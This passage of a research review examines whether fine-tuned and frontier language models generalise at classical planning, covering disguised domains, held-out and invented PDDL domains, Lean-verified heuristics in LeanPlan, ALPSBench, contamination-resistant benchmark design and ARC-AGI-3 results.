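*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* also tested its model on Blocksworld and Logistics with disguised names. The model had solved 98.5 per cent of ordinary Blocksworld instances and every ordinary Logistics instance of familiar length. With the disguised names, it solved no instances in either domain, and none of its plans were legal.

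As mentioned earlier, this model tended to answer disguised Blocksworld problems with the original actions, even when the researchers supplied the first action of the plan in the new vocabulary. Its action sequences would often have been legal in some ordinary Blocksworld problem, but not in the one it was asked to solve. The blocks in its answers did not correspond one-to-one with the objects in the prompt, and some answers put down an "object 1" that existed in neither the original nor the disguised version. This counts against one explanation the study considers, that the model recognised the disguised problem as Blocksworld and then reverted to the version it knew.

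This is the clearest case of recalled wording in these experiments. The disguised prompt had the same layout as the training prompts and began with almost the same words, which may have been enough to trigger a familiar kind of answer.

The model's training seems to have caused this error. It was trained on each domain under only one set of names, so it could do well without using the action descriptions. The anonymised variant from Belcamino and colleagues had to use them, and it solved every Blocksworld instance under names it had never seen. Varying the names in training can evidently prevent a model from reverting to actions from its training, but that variant still failed on Rover and Briefcase.

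### A gain from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produced the only notable success on held-out domains in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*. The researchers continued training their standard model on a tenth of the longer problems from the eight known domains. A valid plan *P* earned a reward of 1. Any other plan earned partial credit for resembling a reference plan *P*<sub>ref</sub>:

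length of the longest unbroken run of actions shared by *P* and *P*<sub>ref</sub> / length of *P*<sub>ref</sub>

The share of valid plans on the remaining longer problems rose from 34.8 to 41.5 per cent. On Storage and the Tower of Hanoi it rose from 0 to 12.5 per cent. On the disguised domains it stayed at 0. The study concludes that the model had developed general planning strategies that work in unseen domains.

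Its own results with repeated attempts suggest a more modest explanation. Before the reinforcement learning, the model already solved 12.2 per cent of the held-out instances with three attempts at each. Afterwards it solved 12.5 per cent, with either one attempt or five. The extra training seems mainly to have helped the model produce on its first attempt plans that it could already produce occasionally. When the researchers applied the same method to a version that they had also trained to correct its mistakes, that version still solved no held-out instances.

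The 12.5 per cent is also an average over two domains, so the model could have solved a quarter of the Hanoi instances and none of the Storage ones. Many programming textbooks contain solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, and Qwen2's pretraining data may well have included some of them. The result shows that a fine-tuned model can produce valid plans outside its fine-tuning domains, but it is weak evidence that the model learned to do so from those domains.

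### Studies that report transfer

Some more recent training studies report better results. The most prominent, *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025), presents a method called PDDL-Instruct. The researchers first trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to explain why each action in a given plan is or is not allowed. The model then wrote its own plans, including the full state before and after every action. The researchers used the errors that VAL found in these plans as feedback for further training, in up to 15 rounds. The model received no feedback in the final test.

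| Domain (100 instances each) | Before training | After explaining given plans | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28% | 78% | 94% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 1% | 32% | 64% |
| Logistics | 11% | 23% | 79% |

Verma and colleagues write that the method improves planning "in a domain-general manner", because the scores rose in all three domains. They also describe the test as using unseen domains, but they report results only for these three and do not name any domain kept out of training. If the training data included all three, the table shows only that the model learned each of them, as the other fine-tuned models did.

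If the training set excluded Mystery Blocksworld, a score of 64 per cent would be a striking improvement on the zero in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, but it would show transfer to new names, not to new rules. If the training set excluded Logistics, the score of 79 per cent there would be far stronger evidence. A list of the training domains would show which were held out.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of transfer in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*. They used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B to translate planning problems from English into PDDL, and a classical planner then searched for the plan. After training on planning domains, the model correctly answered 90 per cent of the questions on a logical deduction test and solved 48 per cent of the trip-planning problems. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, scored 66 and 8 per cent. The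 comparison does not include Qwen2.5-7B before this training, so we cannot tell how much the training added. Because the planner did the searching in the planning problems, those results show skill at translating problems rather than solving them.

Other studies find that models can extend what they have learned to harder problems in the same domain. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own answers, keeping only those a validator had accepted. After five rounds, it solved about three times as many Blocksworld and Sokoban problems as at the start, and five times as many in Rovers. Its longest Blocksworld plans grew from about 20 steps to 35. However, the researchers trained a separate model for each domain and tested it on the same collection of problems that supplied its training examples.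 The longer plans are evidence that the model could build on shorter ones, but they do not show whether the training would help in another domain.

More varied training data might produce the transfer these experiments did not show. In *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*, Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024) found that a diverse set of training instances worked better than a random one. Belcamino and colleagues suspect that the variety has to come from the domains, and that ten domains may be too few for a model to learn anything more general than a separate routine for each.

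They could run a better test with their existing data, which covers twelve domains, by training twelve models and leaving out a different domain each time. At 54 hours per training run, this would take about a month on a single graphics processor. It would give results for twelve held-out domains instead of two, and show whether a model does better when one of its training domains resembles the one left out.

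## Domains invented for the test

An invented domain, unlike a held-out one, cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training. For *LeanPlan* (October 2026), Pereira and colleagues wrote three domains and did not release them before running their experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did well in all three, whereas small fine-tuned models had solved almost nothing in the domains left out of their training.

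For each domain, the model wrote a heuristic instead of plans. The heuristic guided an A\* search for shortest plans, and the model proved in Lean that it was admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the number of steps left to reach the goal.

### Orrery, Cisterns and Qubit Routing

Orrery is about a clockwork model of the solar system. Each wheel has *K* positions around a circle, and couplings link some pairs of wheels. A twist turns one wheel forward by one position and a coupled wheel back by one. The goal is to bring every wheel to its mark in as few twists as possible. Suppose couplings link A to B and B to C. A is one position too far forward, C is one too far back, and B is already at its mark. The solver has to move B off its mark to fix the others. One twist turns A back and B forward, and another turns B back and C forward.

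In Cisterns, hoses connect tanks of water. An action moves one unit through a hose, but only if the source holds at least two units more than the destination. The goal sets exact levels for some of the tanks. If the two levels are *a* and *b*, with *a* ≥ *b* + 2, a transfer changes the sum of the squared levels by

(*a* − 1)² + (*b* + 1)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2 − 2(*a* − *b*) ≤ −2

The sum falls with every transfer, so the solver can never return to an earlier state, and one wrong move can make the goal unreachable. For example, tank A holds two units, its neighbours B and C are empty, and the goal is to have one unit in C. If the solver sends a unit to B, the levels become 1, 1 and 0, and no more water can flow.

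Qubit Routing comes from quantum computing. A quantum program applies a sequence of operations, called gates, to qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. In this domain every gate involves two qubits, which must be neighbours on the chip. The two kinds of action are swapping two neighbouring qubits and executing the next gate. The goal is to execute all the gates in order, and the qubits may end up anywhere.

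Suppose four qubits stand in a row, *a b c d*, and the program has a gate for *a* and *d* followed by a gate for *b* and *c*. Making *a* and *d* neighbours takes two swaps. If the solver moves *a* past *b* and *c*, the row becomes *b c a d*, and both gates can be applied without further swaps, for a total of four actions. If it moves *a* and *d* one step each towards the middle, the row becomes *b a d c*. The first gate can then be applied, but *b* and *c* are at opposite ends and need two more swaps, so the plan takes six actions.

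### The heuristic for Qubit Routing

GPT-5.6 Sol's heuristic counts the remaining gates and adds a lower bound on the number of swaps. The deficit *d*(*g*) of a gate *g* is the distance between its two qubits minus one, so it is zero when they are neighbours. If *r* gates remain, the estimate for a state *s* is

*h*(*s*) = *r* + max( max *d*(*g*), ⌈½ Σ *d*(*g*)⌉ )

The inner maximum covers all remaining gates. The sum covers a set of remaining gates that share no qubits, and the brackets mean rounding up. The program prepares several such sets in advance and uses whichever gives the highest value. For the row *a b c d*, the deficits are 2 and 0, so the estimate is 2 + max(2, 1) = 4, which is correct.

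The heuristic never overestimates because *h* is zero at the goal and no action lowers it by more than one, so any plan from *s* has at least *h*(*s*) actions. A swap moves two qubits by one step each, so it lowers the deficit of any gate by at most one. If no two gates share a qubit, the moved qubits belong to at most two gates, so the sum of the deficits falls by at most two and half the sum by at most one. Executing a gate lowers *r* by one and removes a deficit that was already zero.

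Lean checked this argument against the exact preconditions and effects of the domain's actions, so a half-remembered argument about a similar problem would not have passed. The proof is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could reason from the stated rules, even if the idea behind the heuristic appeared in its training data.

Admissibility alone is easy to achieve, because a heuristic that always returns zero is admissible. Pereira and colleagues therefore accepted a heuristic only if it let LeanPlan solve at least as many training instances as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and explore fewer states in total on the instances that both solved.

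### Coverage in the new domains

The table shows how many test instances each planner solved within 300 seconds. The first results column is for LeanPlan's search without guidance, and comparing it with the next column shows what the heuristics added.

| Domain | LeanPlan, no guidance | LeanPlan, generated heuristic | Scorpion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orrery (90 instances) | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Cisterns (90) | 8 | 25 | 26 |
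| Qubit Routing (90) | 0 | 22 | 7 |
| All new domains (270) | 8 | 67 | 51 |
| Ten competition domains (900) | 154 | 281 | 221 |

LeanPlan solved 16 more instances than Scorpion in the new domains, but 15 of these came from Qubit Routing. If we treat the three domains as a sample, the 95 per cent interval for the average advantage per domain runs from about −16 to 26 instances, so the result is weak evidence of how the two planners would compare in other new domains. LeanPlan's advantage in the competition domains was also uneven, with 42 of the 60 extra instances coming from Spanner, where the heuristic detects when too few spanners are left.

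GPT-5.6 Sol's heuristics raised coverage by 22 percentage points in the new domains and by 14 points in the competition domains, though the gains are not strictly comparable because the instances differ in difficulty. If the model could write good heuristics only for domains it had read about, those for the new domains should have been weak. The new domains were not easy for general methods. LM-cut, a well-known heuristic that works in any domain, solved only 11 of the 270 instances.

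GPT-5.6 Sol worked as an agent that could run the planner and Lean at any time. It had 20 training instances for each new domain, along with Scorpion's results on them. Across all 13 domains, it tried about ten versions of each heuristic on average, which took 70 minutes and cost about $17 per domain. The results therefore show what the model can achieve by combining reasoning with repeated testing.

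The test instances in the new domains had at most about twice as many objects as the largest training instances, whereas some in the competition domains had 57 times as many. The proofs also cover larger instances, but they guarantee only that a heuristic's estimates are never too high, and such a heuristic can still be too weak to guide the search through a large instance.

The Cisterns result shows a drawback of learning from a few examples. Each proof depends on assumptions about the instances, and LeanPlan does not use the heuristic on any instance that violates them. The assumptions for Cisterns held in all 20 training instances but failed in three of the test instances. Scorpion solved one of those three, which accounts for its lead in that domain.

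Three domains are also a small sample. By the same reasoning as for Rover and Briefcase, a model that failed in 60 per cent of all planning domains would succeed in all three of a random sample about 6 per cent of the time.

### How new the problems were

The PDDL file for Qubit Routing was new, but researchers have studied the problem for years under names such as qubit mapping and layout synthesis. In 2019 Gushu Li, Yufei Ding and Yuan Xie published SABRE, a method that chooses swaps using the distances between the qubits of upcoming gates. In 2023 Irfansha Shaik and Jaco van de Pol published two formulations of the problem for classical planners. GPT-5.6 Sol's training data may well have included the idea that distances between qubits are a good guide to the number of swaps. The prompt included the domain's name, which would have made it easy for the model to connect the task to this research.

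This weakens the comparison with Scorpion, since nearly all of LeanPlan's advantage came from Qubit Routing. It affects the broader result less, because the heuristics for Orrery and Cisterns still raised coverage in those two domains from 8 to 45 instances. A disguised version of Qubit Routing would help show how much the literature contributed. The qubits could become dancers who swap places with their neighbours, and the gates could become pairs who must join hands in a fixed order.

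Orrery and Cisterns have no equally obvious source, but they contain familiar mathematics. In Orrery, the order of the twists does not affect the final positions. Once the solver has decided how far each wheel should turn overall, it only has to route those turns through the couplings. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, which many textbooks explain. The rule for moving water in Cisterns resembles mathematical sandpile models, in which a grain rolls into a neighbouring column that is at least two grains lower.

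GPT-5.6 Sol used some of this mathematics. Part of its Cisterns heuristic treats the water as goods to be shipped from places with too much to places with too little, which is the classic transportation problem. That problem was almost certainly in its training data, but the model still had to find that it applied to hoses and tanks, derive a lower bound from it and prove the bound correct. A human expert would work in much the same way, so it would be odd to count the use of a general method against the model. Results in the new domains are good evidence that the model did not recall a strategy made for that domain, but they don't measure how it would do without its general knowledge of mathematics.

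### Writing down the rules

In LeanPlan, a separate program translates the domain's rules into Lean, so the model can't make mistakes in writing them. *ALPSBench*, a benchmark by Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues from a workshop at the 2026 planning conference ICAPS, tests whether models can write the rules correctly themselves.

The researchers wrote 24 new domains by hand, with names such as Laundromat, Firefighter and Watersupply. Eight are easy, eight medium and eight hard. The hard ones use more advanced features of PDDL, such as effects that occur only under certain conditions. Nine models received an English description of each domain, its types of object and its predicates, and had to write the actions in PDDL. In the least detailed version, they were given only each action's name and parameters. They could correct syntax errors up to three times.

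In a separate task, the models had to find mistakes that the researchers had planted in the actions of the medium domains. These are some of the main scores:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The domain file has valid syntax (average of nine models, one-line descriptions) | 94% of easy, 89% of medium and 71% of hard domains |
| Plans from the model's version and the true version work in both (best result) | 5 of 16 easy and medium domains |
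| The same test on hard domains, with one plan from each version per instance (best model) | 34% of 32 instances |
| The model finds a planted mistake of an unspecified kind and names the fact involved (no solved examples) | 75% for the best model, 58% on average |

The second test is strict because it compares up to 400 plans per domain, and a single invalid plan counts as failure. Even allowing for this, models write valid files much more often than they state the right rules.

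A planner can find plans using a file with wrong rules because the file is its only source of information about the domain. In the three-block problem, blue sits on orange and the goal is to have orange on blue. If a model's file omits the rule that the arm can pick up only clear blocks, a planner will find a two-action plan to pick up orange and stack it on blue. Both actions are legal under the faulty rules and the plan reaches the goal, but the arm pulls orange out from under blue. VAL would reject the first action when checking the plan against the true rules.

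The correct four-action plan also works under the faulty rules, because removing a precondition never invalidates a plan. Testing the faulty file with correct plans would therefore miss the error. The experimenter has to check plans made with the model's file against the true domain. A planner that looks for short plans is especially likely to expose the mistake, because a missing precondition often allows a shorter plan.

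Rules that allowed too much were the most common error in the hard domains, perhaps because the models seem to be worse at detecting missing facts than wrong ones. When the models had to find mistakes that the researchers had planted in actions, they named an added wrong fact in 55 per cent of cases on average, but a removed fact in only 45 per cent.

Models may be able to reason about new domains despite these scores. The barest descriptions leave some rules open, so a model could make a sensible guess that differs from the researchers' choice. The models did about as well with only the names and parameters as with a one-line summary of each action. Tantakoun and colleagues attribute this to what models already associate with names such as `light-fire` and `pick-up-package`. The task therefore depends heavily on knowledge of the world, even though the domains are new. The models tested were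 released between 2023 and 2025 and had at most 8,192 tokens for reasoning, so their scores are a poor guide to what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

### What novelty can secure

If a domain is new, a model cannot have memorised a plan, program or strategy written for it, but the domain may still resemble a known one. People who design new domains usually know the old ones well and may reuse parts of them without meaning to. Tantakoun and colleagues excluded domains that only renamed existing ones, but they allowed common actions such as `pick-up` and describe the rules of their easy domains as typical of well-known planning benchmarks.

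A program can check whether two instances are identical except for their names, at least if the instances are small. Ruling out that an old strategy still works is harder. For example, a new version of Ferry might have a boat that holds two cars. No renaming turns this into ordinary Ferry, because some plans load two cars at once, but the old method of carrying one car at a time still solves every instance. Before using a new domain, experimenters could ask a model which known domain it most resembles, then check whether the usual strategy for that domain also solves the new one.

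An invented domain also stops being new once it is published, as happened with Mystery Blocksworld. The appendices of *LeanPlan* describe the rules of all three new domains and explain the heuristics that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for them, and Pereira and colleagues plan to release the files. The same test would therefore be weaker evidence about a model trained in 2027, which may have seen this material in training.

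### Private tests and generated domains

One remedy is to keep part of the test private. Tantakoun and colleagues plan to publish the English descriptions of their domains but not the correct PDDL files. Researchers would submit their models' answers to a server, which would return only the scores. The team also plans to add new domains from time to time and embed hidden markers that could reveal whether a model has trained on the files.

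Withholding the PDDL files only partly protects a test whose domain descriptions are public, because anyone can write PDDL files from the descriptions and publish them. Even when a test is fully private, testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Outsiders also have to trust the organisers that the hidden domains are new and the scoring is fair.

Another remedy is to generate new domains automatically for each test. PDDLFuse, a tool that Vedant Khandelwal, Amit Sheth and Forest Agostinelli presented in 2024, combines existing domains into new ones and lets the user adjust their difficulty. Domains are harder to generate than instances because an instance generator only has to vary the objects, starting state and goal, while a domain generator has to produce rules that work together.

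There is no shortage of domains to invent, even with only five facts and three actions. An action that requires a fact can keep it or delete it, and an action that does not require the fact can leave it alone, add it or delete it. That makes five options for each fact, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible actions and 3,125³, or about 30 billion, combinations of three actions. Reordering the facts and actions accounts for at most 5! × 3! = 720 versions of each domain, so more than 42 million domains remain that differ in more than their names.

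Most randomly generated domains would make poor tests because their goals would be trivial or impossible. A classical planner can filter them by keeping only domains whose instances need plans of a suitable length. Naming is harder. Random rules have no natural meaning, so their names must either be meaningless, which can make the reasoning harder, or suggest a meaning that does not quite fit the rules. Combining existing domains gives more sensible rules, but the old strategies may still work. If a generator merges Ferry with Blocksworld, a model might solve the result by moving all the cars first and then rearranging the blocks. The generator can prevent this by making the parts affect each other, for example by having the ferry carry the blocks.

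### Games with unstated rules

In all these planning tests, the model knows the possible facts and the goal, and it usually knows what each action does. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, does not provide this information. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that the player receives only a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. The player has to work out which cells form objects, what the actions do and what counts as winning before it can plan reliably. Every experiment uses an action, and the score compares the number of actions the player took with the number people needed when they first saw the game.

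Progress has been very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for those two models in May 2026. The table shows later scores on non-public games. Between moves, the standard set-up keeps only the notes a model chooses to write. The best listed scores for the three newest models come from set-ups that also keep their hidden reasoning.

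| Model | Standard set-up | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The best scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except GPT-6 Astra's. That model's best and standard scores both come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores of the two November models.

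GPT-5.6 Sol wrote LeanPlan's heuristics, so its low score here needs explaining. Memory was part of the problem. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the gain came from letting the model retain its reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test its predictions against what had already happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games with this method and 13 per cent without it. The 95 per cent is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran games that had gone badly and kept the better score. But the model's weights were the same in both cases, so much of its difficulty lay in keeping and testing a description of the game.

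ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 sometimes understood the immediate effect of an action in ARC-AGI-3 but drew the wrong conclusion about the game as a whole. This resembles the problem in ALPSBench, except that an ARC-AGI-3 player can discover the mistake when a move does not have the expected result. The models in ALPSBench received feedback only on their syntax, so the feedback did not reveal missing preconditions.

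A model cannot reach 100 per cent on unpublished games by recalling their solutions. However, developers can practise on the public games, which have the same format. ARC Prize also notes that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. A single score combines exploration, finding the rules, identifying the goal and planning, so a low score could come from a failure at any of these. To isolate planning, an experimenter could give one group of models the rules and goal of each game in PDDL and let another group discover them. The difference between their scores would measure how much having to discover the rules and goal lowers performance.
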